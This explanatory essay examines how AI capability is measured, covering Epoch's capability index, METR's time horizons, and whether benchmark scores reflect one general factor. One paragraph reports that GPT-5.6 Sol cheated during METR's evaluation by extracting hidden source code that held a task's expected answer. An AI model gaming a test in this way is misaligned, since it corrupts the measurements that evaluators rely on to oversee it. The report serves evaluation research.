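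In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives values of 166 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart announced a record of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2 in *The Epoch Brief* in November 2026. Epoch refits the whole statistical model as results come in, so older values can shift slightly. The order can also depend on the subject. GPT-6 Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics benchmarks alone, but on software engineering it scored 164, behind Fable 5.1 at 167. One dimension may therefore not fit the data.

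Epoch warns that a value means nothing by itself, but it calls the scale linear, so in theory a rise from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. That would make the index an interval scale. The two anchor models don't justify this, because they only fix the zero and the size of a point. Whether two gaps are equal depends on the logistic curve, which Ho and colleagues chose because it was simple and roughly matched how scores behave.

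The index also depends on smaller modelling choices. Epoch has since moved it to a Bayesian model, which Barry (2026), in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, says gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty. Tim H (2026), in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped*, reports that the new version depends on how Epoch treats perfect scores. A logistic curve reaches 100% only at infinite capability, so Epoch counts a perfect score as slightly less than 100%. With a slope of 1, counting it as 99% puts the AI model's capability 4.6 units above the test's difficulty, while counting it as 99.9% puts it 6.9 units above.

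### METR's time horizon

METR measures a task's difficulty by how long people take to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human working time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. It doesn't measure how long the model works, since models are usually several times faster than people on tasks they can do.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and asks them to complete each task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so one person who needs an hour and another who needs four hours give a two-hour task. For some tasks METR has no reliable timings and relies on estimates. These people know little about the surrounding project, so a two-hour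 task is one that a new employee or a freelancer could finish in two hours. The model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

chance of success = σ(α(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person takes to do the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and α sets how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The formula has the same form as Epoch's, with log h as the capability and log t as the difficulty. The important difference is that METR bases difficulty on how long people take, whereas Epoch infers it from the models' scores.

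The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success, so it is always shorter than the 50% time horizon. Suppose the odds of success halve each time a task doubles in length. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours then has odds of 1 to 1 at two hours, 2 to 1 at one hour and 4 to 1 at 30 minutes. Odds of 4 to 1 are an 80% chance, so its 80% time horizon is 30 minutes.

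*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, estimated it at about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, and found that time horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. GPT-5 later reached 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A 50% time horizon therefore reflects differences between tasks of similar length as well as luck on each attempt.

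In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, METR needs tasks the model can do and plenty of longer ones it usually can't. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has 228 tasks, but only 31 take people eight hours or more. When a model solves most of those 31 too, the 50% estimate depends on a few failures and may be a length for which METR has no tasks.

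Errors in the human times make this worse. They flatten the fitted curve, and a flatter curve crosses 50% later if most of the tasks are shorter than the time horizon. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for this might lower the 50% time horizons of the best models by about 30%, but cannot rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. Small samples were already a problem before models reached the end of the suite. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks covered the range from one to four hours, where the time horizons of the leading 2025 models fell. A reply to that post makes a good case for the exponential trend, which rests on six years of models and on similar trends in other datasets, but that case does not support the estimate for any one model.

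Models can also cheat. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, the model extracted hidden source code containing the expected answer to one task. It cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup, and its measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated its cheating attempts.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is METR's November 2026 update. It added more open-ended tasks and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding. One task was to design new tests for AI models, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Longer tasks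 alone can't solve the problem for work like this, because someone first has to decide what counts as success.

### Whether minutes solve the problem of scale

A minute looks like a better unit than a point on Epoch's index because it exists independently of AI and has a true zero. "Twice as much" only makes sense on scales with a true zero, which are called ratio scales. Two hours is twice as long as one, but 20°C isn't twice as hot as 10°C. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, a forum post that criticises people for reading trends into benchmark scores, is less critical of time horizons because they estimate a real-world quantity.

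However, the number of minutes depends on whom METR times. Lewis (2026), in *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, notes that METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than its contractors on tasks taken from METR's code. Timing faster people would shorten every time horizon but probably wouldn't change the doubling time much, because dividing all the lengths by ten leaves their ratios the same.

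A model's time horizon also depends on the kind of work. In a note on the measure's limitations, METR (2026) reports that time horizons in mathematics are fairly similar to those in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by sight. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's time horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. A model therefore has many time horizons, and averaging them into a general one would require weights, just as averaging benchmark scores does.

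Even within software, equal numbers of minutes probably don't represent equal amounts of ability. Lewis compares Claude Opus 4.5, which has a 50% time horizon of 293 minutes, with its successor Opus 4.6, at 719 minutes. If ability is proportional to minutes, this upgrade added more ability than all AI research up to Opus 4.5. Lewis concedes that Opus 4.6 was somewhat above the trend and that measurements this high are uncertain. But if time horizons double at a steady rate, each doubling still adds as many minutes as all the progress before it.

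Lewis suggests that the exponential growth comes from people rather than AI, because the time a person needs for a task grows exponentially as the task gets harder for them. A question that a doctoral student in mathematics answers quickly might take Lewis weeks with the textbooks, but he doubts that the student is hundreds of times better at mathematics. Psychologists often model completion times this way, with each extra unit of difficulty multiplying the time. If Lewis is right, ability is closer to the logarithm of the time horizon, and exponential growth in time horizons means steady growth in ability.

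Epoch's index fits this suggestion. When Epoch launched it, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of METR's time horizon, so gains of 10 and 20 points would mean time horizons four and sixteen times as long. Epoch's fairly straight line and METR's steep curve therefore largely show the same data on different axes, and the choice of axis makes progress look gradual in one chart and explosive in the other.

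### Lewis's case against every axis

Lewis argues that AI capability has no good vertical axis, not even a logarithmic one. A test score at best measures how well a model answers questions of that kind, which is only related to what people care about, such as how good the model is at mathematics. Rankings based on scores are still fairly reliable. If one student gets 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another gets 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but nobody would conclude that the first is 50% better. The scores would show how much better only if they measured the ability to answer such questions almost exactly, and that ability corresponded almost exactly to mathematical ability.

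Speed can be measured with one number, so we know that a sprinter twice as fast as Usain Bolt would run 100 metres in about five seconds. It's much less clear what a footballer twice as good as Zinedine Zidane would be like, though Zidane was clearly better than an average professional. Lewis thinks AI capability is more like footballing ability.

Whether progress appears to be slowing can depend on the scale used to measure it. Suppose the best model scores 50% on a test in one year and 73%, 88% and 95% in the next three. The yearly gains shrink from 23 percentage points to 15 and then 7. But measured in log-odds, the natural logarithm of the number of right answers for each wrong one, the gain is about 1 every year.

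| Year | Score | Gain in percentage points | Odds | Gain in odds | Log-odds | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | – | 1.0 | – | 0 | – |
| 2 | 73% | 23 | 2.7 | 1.7 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 88% | 15 | 7.4 | 4.7 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 95% | 7 | 20 | 12.7 | 3 | 1 |

Progress is slowing down in percentage points, speeding up in odds and steady in log-odds. Each can be the right measure for some purpose. If a company earns a fixed fee for every correct answer, its income follows the percentage. The odds matter more when every error stops a machine, because they are the average number of successes between failures. The logistic curve in Epoch's index uses log-odds, so with a constant slope it would show these four years as steady progress.

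Lewis points out that Ho and colleagues also tried a straight line cut off at 0% and 100%, which fitted the data about as well as the logistic curve. With that line, the yearly gains in the table would shrink. But Lewis considers this a fairly minor problem for the index as a whole, because a model's value depends on many tests of different difficulty, and most of them are informative only in the middle of their range, where the two curves are similar. Switching curves would change some of the gaps between neighbouring models but not the broad trend.

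He is more concerned about how researchers choose the tests. They design new benchmarks to separate the current leading models, so the tests change along with the models. If newer tests cover narrower ranges of ability, a small improvement produces a large rise in score. Epoch's slopes are supposed to correct for this, but the correction is reliable only if every benchmark has the same S-shaped curve, shifted and stretched. Without that assumption, the data supports only a ranking.

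The mix of benchmarks may affect how fast progress appears to be. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and METR's time horizons show a smaller acceleration of 40% later that year. Epoch connects this with the arrival of reasoning models. But researchers also introduced many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and reasoning at that time, and these suit reasoning models. Lewis found that benchmarks released since 2024 have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as those of earlier ones. The index may therefore have come to give more weight to what the new models do best.

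METR's agreement may not be independent evidence either. Its suite combines very short tasks with longer ones, and Lewis argues that the longer tasks separate models more sharply. In support, he reports that changing all of Opus 4.6's failures on short tasks to successes lowers its 50% time horizon by about 25%, although a measure of ability shouldn't fall when a model does better. The extra successes make the fitted curve steeper, so it crosses 50% at a shorter task length.

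Lewis calls his explanation far from conclusive, since a real acceleration would fit the same data. In simulations without any acceleration, Ho and colleagues' detection method still found one 38% of the time on average. The case for an acceleration in 2024 is therefore weaker than two agreeing charts suggest, but Lewis hasn't shown that there was none.

### Prediction, money and other replies

These numbers predict results that weren't used to calculate them, which is a good reply to Lewis. Ho and colleagues fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the METR time horizon, using about 60% of the models that had both measures, and then used the line to predict the time horizons of the other 40%. Capability explained 85% of the variation, compared with a median of 62% for 18 individual benchmarks. An arbitrary mixture of test scores would be unlikely to do this well. Lewis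 accepts that models that do better on some tests tend to do better on others, which gives "more capable" some general meaning.

Successful prediction supports the ranking of the models more than the distances between them. If every capability score C were replaced with e^C, the ranking would stay the same and a forecaster could adjust the formula to make exactly the same predictions, but the gaps between the best models would be much larger. The original scores have the advantage of a straight-line relationship with the logarithm of the time horizon. That relationship would be fair evidence that both scales had the spacing right if the scales were independent, but Epoch and METR both use logistic curves and rely heavily on technical tasks with checkable answers.

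Readers raised other objections in the comments on Lewis's essay, *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*. One proposed taking the logarithm of METR's time horizon, which makes the trend straight. Lewis answered that this makes a convenient chart but doesn't determine whether ability is proportional to the time horizon or to its logarithm. Another reader doubted that the exact shape of the curve usually matters if nearly every measure is improving. That is reasonable for someone deciding whether to take AI seriously, but an estimate of how many years are left to prepare depends on the curve's shape.

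Lewis leaves open the possibility that AI measurement will improve as thermometers did. Early thermometers with different liquids spaced degrees slightly differently, and physicists resolved this by refining their theory and instruments together. It helped that the differences were small, since most liquids expand almost evenly. AI measures differ more, with some showing progress as a straight line and others as an exponential curve.

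Lewis thinks money may be the least bad measure. It has a true zero, and people care about it directly. There is little good evidence that a model is worth twice as much if it can do tasks twice as long, as one might expect from the fact that employers pay for labour by the hour. As time horizons rose from about one hour to five in 2025 and 2026, METR's estimates of AI's effect on software engineers' productivity went from a loss of 20% to a gain of about 20%, with many caveats. METR's note on limitations adds that when OpenAI tested models on freelance software jobs, the price of a job did not correlate with the models' success rate. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data on OpenAI's and Google's internal use of AI to argue that models manage much shorter tasks in messy real work than METR's chart suggests.

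Revenue has the opposite weakness. Dollars are a sound unit, but revenue measures what people pay for models, which also depends on competition, advertising and how quickly companies reorganise their work. A sound unit also doesn't make it safe to extrapolate a trend. One reader observed that if Anthropic's revenue kept growing at its present rate, it would equal the rest of the world's economic output in about three years.

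### What a ranking is enough for

Many claims about AI require only a ranking, such as the claim that Claude Fable 5.2 does better than GPT-6 Astra on Epoch's collection of benchmarks, or that larger models outperform smaller ones trained in the same way. The bare prediction that scaling will produce AGI also doesn't depend on how far apart models are. It requires only that some future model reach human level, assuming that human level has a place in the ranking.

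A ranking is also enough to compare what it takes to reach the same score. If the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls tenfold in a year, that fall is measured in dollars, so nobody needs to know how much ability the score represents. Toby Ord's comparison of reinforcement learning with longer reasoning holds up for the same reason, since both methods had to produce the same rise in accuracy on the same contest. Likewise, METR can report how fast time horizons double on its own tasks without assuming anything about general ability.

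Claims about the speed of AI progress in general do require a scale with measured distances. Examples are "progress doubled in 2024", "this was the largest jump yet" and "we are halfway to AGI". METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic, which Zvi summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, makes a similar claim. It finds that capabilities are now advancing roughly twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, based partly on progress on Epoch's index. That range covers statistical uncertainty, but a different scale could give an entirely different answer. Calling a system "ten times more capable" also requires a true zero of capability.

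Forecasts that extend a line have the same problem. In the table above, the yearly gains are 23, 15 and 7 percentage points, each 8 smaller than the last. If that pattern continues, scores will peak at about 95% and never reach 99%. But the gains in log-odds are steady, and if they continue, scores will reach 99% less than two years after the last result. Both patterns fit the four scores almost perfectly.

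## Whether test scores point to one general ability

A single number summarizes a model's capability well only if models that do well on one test also tend to do well on the others. Psychologists have studied this pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman observed that scores on different mental tests were positively correlated. He proposed that a single general intelligence, which he called *g*, contributed to all of the scores.

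When all the tests in a set correlate positively, psychologists call the pattern a positive manifold. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between human mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one.

### From correlations to one factor

Principal component analysis is a common way to find out how many dimensions a set of scores has. It first rescales every test to the same average and spread, so that no test counts for more just because its scores vary more. It then finds the weighted sum of the tests on which the test-takers differ most, called the first principal component. The share of the total variation this component captures is the variance it explains. Each later component is the weighted sum that captures the most of the remaining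 variation, until none is left.

With two tests that correlate at 0.8, the first component is simply the average of the two scores and explains 90% of the variance. The second is the difference between them and explains the other 10%. If the two tests were unrelated, each component would explain half. For K tests that all correlate equally at r, the first component explains

(1 + (K − 1) × r) / K

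If twelve tests all correlate with each other at 0.47, a typical value for people, the first component explains 51% of the variance. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports a similar 40 to 60% for human tests. A large first component is therefore mostly another way of stating that the average correlation is high, and it adds little further evidence.

Factor analysis is a related method that first separates the variance the tests share from the variance specific to each. Some studies report a factor's share of all the variance and others its share of only the shared variance, so their percentages are not directly comparable. With either method, researchers must decide how many dimensions to keep. They often use parallel analysis, which runs the same calculation on random data of the same size and keeps only the dimensions that explain more variance than chance would produce.

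### Other causes of the same pattern

Krakauer distinguishes two things that people call *g*. Psychometric *g* is the first component, a statistical summary of the scores. Psychological *g* is a single mental capacity that causes people to do well or badly on tests in general. Psychometric *g* is well established. It helps predict education, job performance and health, and general factors from quite different sets of tests correlate with each other above 0.95. But these findings don't establish that a single capacity causes the scores, because other mechanisms produce the same correlations.

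In 1916, Godfrey Thomson proposed a way for test scores to correlate without a general ability. On his sampling theory, the mind has many small elements, and each test draws on many of them. Suppose there are 100 independent elements and each test uses a random half. Any two tests then share about 25 elements, and their scores correlate at about 0.5. The first principal component of twelve such tests would explain about 54% of the variance, even though there is no general ability.

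In 2006, Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed mutualism, the theory that separate abilities help each other grow. For example, a larger vocabulary makes reading easier, and reading enlarges the vocabulary. In a simple version with two abilities, a person's starting talents are unrelated, but every point in one ability adds a quarter of a point to the other. The two abilities then correlate at 0.47, again without a common cause.

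The cause of the correlations between test scores matters to the prediction that scaling will produce AGI, because it determines how far improvement carries over to untested tasks. On Thomson's theory, a model improves on an untested task only if training happens to add the elements that task needs. Mutualism predicts that improvement spreads only to abilities supported by those that are already growing.

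### One factor, two or three

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), an early factor analysis of language models, covered 29 models and 27 tasks. The analysis produced three factors, which the researchers interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next token). Factor analysis usually requires far more than 29 test-takers, so they repeated it with a Bayesian method, which also produced three factors.

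Ilić and Gignac had a much larger sample. They started with 3,862 language models from a public repository and removed near-copies, leaving 591 with scores on 12 tests. Every pair of tests correlated positively, at 0.73 on average, well above the human figure. They expected four narrower abilities beneath the general one, but a statistical model with that structure gave impossible results, and one with only a single factor fitted poorly. Their final version has a general factor, which explains 66% of the variance, and a smaller factor for knowledge and reading. Scores on the general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters. They rose steeply up to about 10 billion parameters and more gradually after that.

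Part of the difference from people comes from test length. Models can answer thousands of questions without tiring, and a test of 1,000 questions contains less random error than one of 40, which makes correlations higher. But on the six shortest tests, the average correlation between models' scores was 0.63, still higher than the human average.

Epoch AI found a similar pattern on newer and harder tests. Across 17 benchmarks, the median correlation between models' rankings was 0.73. It was 0.79 for pairs of the same kind, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for pairs of different kinds. A model's rank on a mathematics test thus predicts its rank on a coding test nearly as well as its rank on another mathematics test.

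Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* used principal component analysis to look for patterns in benchmark scores beyond a single general ability. The first component weighted all the benchmarks positively and explained about half of the variance. The second was only just larger than chance would produce. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, but weak at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence the name "Claudiness", and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

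Epoch AI uses the second component, "Claudiness", to compare two explanations for the first. In a "deep" world, models have one underlying ability, and raising it improves them at everything. In a "contingent" world, models have many unrelated abilities, and these rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding without its models also becoming exceptional at advanced mathematics.

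This resembles the dispute between Spearman and Thomson, but developers can run experiments that psychologists can't. A company could train a model heavily in one field and measure how much it improves in others. Correlations among finished models' test scores can't replace that experiment, because readers can't tell from them what each company trained for.

### What one factor leaves out

Two analyses of scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis also found a single dominant dimension. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed 156 models on 10 benchmarks and found one factor that explained 75% of the variance. The paper interprets this as strong evidence of a general capability, but also as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

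Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, asked whether economic benchmarks, which imitate paid professional work, measure anything that other benchmarks do not. He collected scores on 12 benchmarks, four of them economic, for 421 model configurations (a configuration is a model at one setting, such as high reasoning effort). Only 96 configurations had all 12 scores. Parallel analysis supported just one factor, and the economic benchmarks did not form a factor of their own.

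Zhu then tried to predict models' scores on each economic benchmark from their scores on the other eleven benchmarks. A model's average score on those eleven explained 77% of the variance. Using three factors instead of the average raised this to 81%, a statistically reliable improvement. The three factors also gave better predictions for seven of the eight non-economic benchmarks. But when he used decision trees, which were less accurate overall, the average predicted scores better than the three factors did.

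These results are compatible. Parallel analysis counts a second factor only if it is larger than random data of the same size would usually produce, which is a demanding standard with 96 cases. Patterns too weak to meet that standard can still improve a prediction. Finding only one statistically significant factor therefore doesn't mean that models have only one ability. The remaining few percent could matter to a buyer comparing two models if it concerns the work the buyer needs done.

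### Krakauer's rise and fall of G

Krakauer, of the Santa Fe Institute, asks whether the general factor among models is getting stronger or weaker. He collected published scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025. His main analysis uses the 19 models with scores on all five of these benchmarks: MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), GSM8K (school arithmetic problems), MATH (competition mathematics), HumanEval (short programming tasks) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). The first component, which he calls G, explains 90% of the variance, and the second explains 7%.

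Krakauer then drops GPQA Diamond, which leaves 22 models, and repeats the analysis within four periods. The table gives his results with two further columns. One is the lowest share the first component could have with that many models and four benchmarks. The other is the share it exceeds only 5% of the time when he shuffles the scores at random. He could calculate this second figure for only two of the periods.

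| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component | Lowest possible | Chance threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | 50% | – |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 25% | 61% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 25% | 64% |
| September 2024 to 2025 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | 33% | – |

The "fall" in Krakauer's title is largest between 2023 and the last period, from 92% to 64%, when reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 arrived. He suggests that a second factor was emerging, which separates models that search deeply for an answer from those that recall a lot. But the last figure comes from four models, which he says are too few to confirm it.

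We can learn little from four models because the largest component must explain a substantial share of the variation, whatever the scores are. Two models are two points, which always lie on a straight line, so one component explains all the variation. Three points always lie in a plane, so three models allow at most two components. In general, *n* models allow at most *n* − 1. Four models therefore allow at most three, and since the three shares must add up to 100%, the largest is at least a third.

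The share is usually well above this minimum by chance alone. With seven models, the first component reaches 64% or more in about one random shuffle in twenty, and this one-in-twenty threshold is higher with fewer models. Four unrelated benchmarks could therefore easily produce a result of 64% with four models, so we can't use that result to judge whether the general factor weakened, disappeared or stayed the same.

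Krakauer has a better argument for a decline. Across all five benchmarks, the first component explains 92% of the variance among seven models from 2023–24 and 77% among seven from mid-2024. He attributes the drop to companies specialising their models in different ways, and argues that time cannot explain it because models within a period are only months apart. However, the earlier period lasted about a year and the later one about six months. Scores were rising at rates from 9 points a year on MMLU to 34 on MATH, so newer models had more time in the earlier period to pull ahead on every benchmark at once. Seven models per period is also too few to be confident about a difference of 15 percentage points.

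Krakauer also reports that the direction of G, meaning its weights on the benchmarks, shifted by 6.4 degrees when the model DeepSeek V3 joined the sample. Removing that model alone from the full sample turns G back by about the same amount. Two directions 6.4 degrees apart are almost identical, with a cosine of 0.994. Krakauer connects the shift with models using tools such as code interpreters for routine work. This explanation is hard to accept for these scores, because the benchmarks were designed for models working without tools.

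Krakauer claims that models have specialised abilities hidden under the general one, but the negative correlations he cites mostly follow from the arithmetic. After he subtracts the first component from the scores, 7 of the 10 pairs of benchmarks correlate negatively and the average correlation is −0.24, which he interprets as trade-offs. The first component weights the five benchmarks almost equally, so subtracting it leaves roughly how far each score is above or below the model's own average. If a model is above its average on one benchmark, it has to be below it on others. Five equally correlated benchmarks with no trade-offs would give an average correlation of −0.25.

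After the subtraction, MATH and GPQA Diamond still correlate at 0.59, and GSM8K and HumanEval at 0.53, whereas GSM8K and GPQA Diamond correlate at −0.80. Hard reasoning and routine execution seem to form separate groups in this small sample. But no sample that Krakauer could test had a second component larger than chance would produce.

### What can inflate the general factor

Mixing old and new models is the most obvious source of inflated correlations between tests. Suppose two tests are uncorrelated among models of the same generation, and scores on each have a standard deviation of 10 points. If the next generation scores 40 points higher on both, an equal mixture of the two generations will show a correlation of 0.8. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own correlations, because models released years apart differ on almost any task.

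Researchers can correct for this by predicting each model's score from its release date and analysing only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. When Krakauer did this for his 19 models, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations stayed positive. In Zhu's data, the first factor's share of the common variance fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. This last drop is uncertain, with a margin of error from a 5-point rise to a 33-point fall.

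Model size also accounts for part of the correlation between test scores. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed 19 reasoning and language tasks from a public leaderboard and found a dominant factor that explained 72% of the common variance. This factor correlated with the number of parameters, and he suspects that the general factors in earlier studies also largely reflected size. Controlling for size reduced the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48, which is about the same as for human tests.

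These corrections may not be right, however. Newer and larger models score higher partly because scaling and better training have made them more capable, and the corrections remove that progress along with any distortion. Someone who thinks scaling raises a general ability would expect the general factor to correlate with model size. The corrected figures are best for testing whether models of the same age and size still differ in some general way, and such models evidently do.

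The choice of statistical method can matter as much as correcting for size. Even without controlling for size, Kearns's dominant factor split into two large ones, with 41% and 37% of the common variance, when he assumed an S-shaped relationship between ability and score instead of a straight line. Yet a similar transformation of Zhu's scores raised the first factor's share from 74.5% to 91.8%. A difference of 10 or 20 percentage points between two studies that used different methods could therefore come from the methods alone.

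Shared training data is harder to correct for. Krakauer points out that language models are trained on largely the same internet text, and companies know which benchmarks their customers will look at. Two models trained on similar material and aimed at the same benchmarks can improve on the same tests without having any general ability in common. This is close to Thomson's theory, with pieces of training data as the elements. Epoch AI suggests checking whether scores on an unusual benchmark, one that no company has prepared for, also follow the general factor. But outsiders don't know what the models were trained on, so they can't tell which tasks are unusual for a given model.

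The choice of benchmarks can also predetermine the result. Nine of the twelve tests that Ilić and Gignac used consist of questions from MMLU, and the three on general knowledge correlate with each other at 0.98 or more. Ilić and Gignac note that even the verbal parts of a standard human intelligence test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60. None of the twelve measures spatial ability. They acknowledge that this selection probably strengthened their general factor, so they avoid calling it "artificial general intelligence". Epoch AI's component analysis included video, computer use and a factory-building game, and this variety may be one reason its first component explained only about half of the variance.

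### Choosing the abilities in advance

The ADeLe Team thinks factor analysis is the wrong tool for AI. A factor analysis can detect an ability only if the test-takers differ in it. Nearly every current chatbot writes grammatical English, so grammar explains none of the differences between them and cannot appear as a factor. Neither can an ability that every model lacks. The population of AI models also changes every few months, whereas human populations change slowly and psychologists have spent decades assembling varied tests for them. The team blames these two problems for the conflicting reports of one, two and three factors.

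*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates benchmark questions on 18 scales defined in advance, covering abilities such as reasoning, attention and knowledge of particular sciences. Each scale has a rubric describing what a question at each level demands, and language models use the rubrics to rate every question. The paper then plots a model's success rate against the level of demand to estimate the level the model can handle on each scale. Adding a new model can shift the values on Epoch's index, but it doesn't change a question's rating on these scales.

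The profiles can predict whether a model will answer a particular question correctly. The researchers tested these predictions for 15 models, using kinds of task they had left out when fitting the method. Given one question that a model got right and one that it got wrong, the method rated the first as more likely to be answered correctly 73% to 85% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing. A single overall score can't predict which questions a model will get right, because it is the same for every question.

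That is a real advantage, but the number of scales, 18, was chosen rather than discovered. If models' levels on all the scales rise together, a factor analysis of the profiles would again find a general factor. The ADeLe Team also considers the claim that models have only one to three abilities inconsistent with the claim that their abilities are jagged, meaning that models are superhuman at some tasks and poor at others that people find easy. Both claims can be true if all models are jagged in the same way.

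### Comparing models with people

Suppose three models score 90, 80 and 70 on a mathematics test, and 40, 30 and 20 on a test of visual puzzles. The two tests correlate perfectly, so one component explains all the variance, even though every model is far better at mathematics than at puzzles. A person who scores 50 in mathematics and 95 on the puzzles would come last in mathematics and first on the puzzles, so no single position among the models would reflect both results.

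A general factor describes how members of one group differ from each other. A strong factor among models is good reason to expect that the best model on ten benchmarks will also do well on a similar eleventh. It doesn't show that the factor is the same as human *g*, or that people can be measured on it. A strong factor also doesn't imply high ability, since Ilić and Gignac note that researchers have found general factors in dogs and deer.

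Most people solve nearly all the puzzles on abstract reasoning benchmarks such as the original ARC-AGI but do about as well as chance on GPQA's science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern. A 2026 extension of Epoch's index therefore estimates four abilities for each test-taker instead of one, and it includes several groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. The four abilities roughly correspond to abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agentic work and older question-answering tests. Together they predict left-out scores much better than a single ability does. The extended index puts the leading models above every human group in scientific knowledge but below human experts on abstract puzzles.

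The data are only just enough to support four abilities. The average test-taker has scores on 6% of the benchmarks, and without extra assumptions the program found different sets of abilities in different runs. Its designers had to assume, for example, that experts are at least as good as average people at everything, and that each new model in a family is probably better than the last. Even then, four of the ten final runs placed the human groups differently, mainly on agentic work, where few people have taken the tests.

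## Arguments for and against a single scale of intelligence

Correlated test scores are a reason to rank one language model above another, but the prediction of AGI depends on a scale that also includes people. Critics attacked the idea of such a scale long before language models existed.

### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected to researchers who described each new program as a first step towards AI. He called this the "first-step fallacy", a term he took from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. People who commit the fallacy imagine a continuum with AI at the far end, so they count any improvement in a program as progress, however trivial. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, said it was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

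Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, found the same habit in later AI. Admirers said that Deep Blue had begun an AI revolution, IBM presented Watson as the start of a new era in computing, and others called GPT-3 a step towards general intelligence. Like Dreyfus, Mitchell thinks the obstacle on this supposed continuum is common sense, the everyday knowledge that people use without noticing. In the 1980s, programs that followed rules written by human experts often failed in new situations, because the experts had also relied on knowledge they never wrote down.

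Dreyfus's comparison to a monkey climbing a tree to reach the moon is more relevant to methods of building AI than to whether intelligence has a single scale. Height is a single scale, and the monkey moves up it by climbing, but it can't reach the moon because no tree is tall enough. Similarly, intelligence could be a single quantity and a given method of building AI could still stop making progress far below human level. Dreyfus's argument is therefore mainly a challenge to the premise that scaling can provide everything AGI needs.

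The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied to Mitchell that it was misleading to deny that GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence, given its few-shot learning (picking up a task from examples in its prompt). He agreed that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited data, such as the video game StarCraft, and tasks with little. Few-shot learning begins to close that gap. GPT-3 is a much better candidate for a step towards general intelligence than Deep Blue, because it could attempt tasks that nobody had designed it for, whereas Deep Blue could only play chess. Ngo's reply leaves open how many more steps are needed and whether the same method would be enough to achieve them.

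Mitchell's discussion of difficulty gives a more direct reason to doubt the scale. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is fairly easy to get computers to adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. His explanation is that seeing and moving evolved over a billion years, so people do these things without noticing how hard they are. If people and machines shared one scale, we would expect tasks to have roughly the same order of difficulty for both. But anyone who can multiply six-digit numbers in their head can also recognise a cup, while a pocket calculator can do only the multiplication.

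Ngo thought Moravec's observation also left open the possibility that mathematics and physics might turn out to be easy for machines, as chess and Go had. Another reader objected that chess is a finite game, while mathematics is open-ended. The new proofs that AI systems produced in 2026 suggest that Ngo was right to keep an open mind about mathematics. But they don't support a single scale of intelligence, because a system that proves new theorems and still fails at something a child can do is harder to place on that scale than a calculator is.

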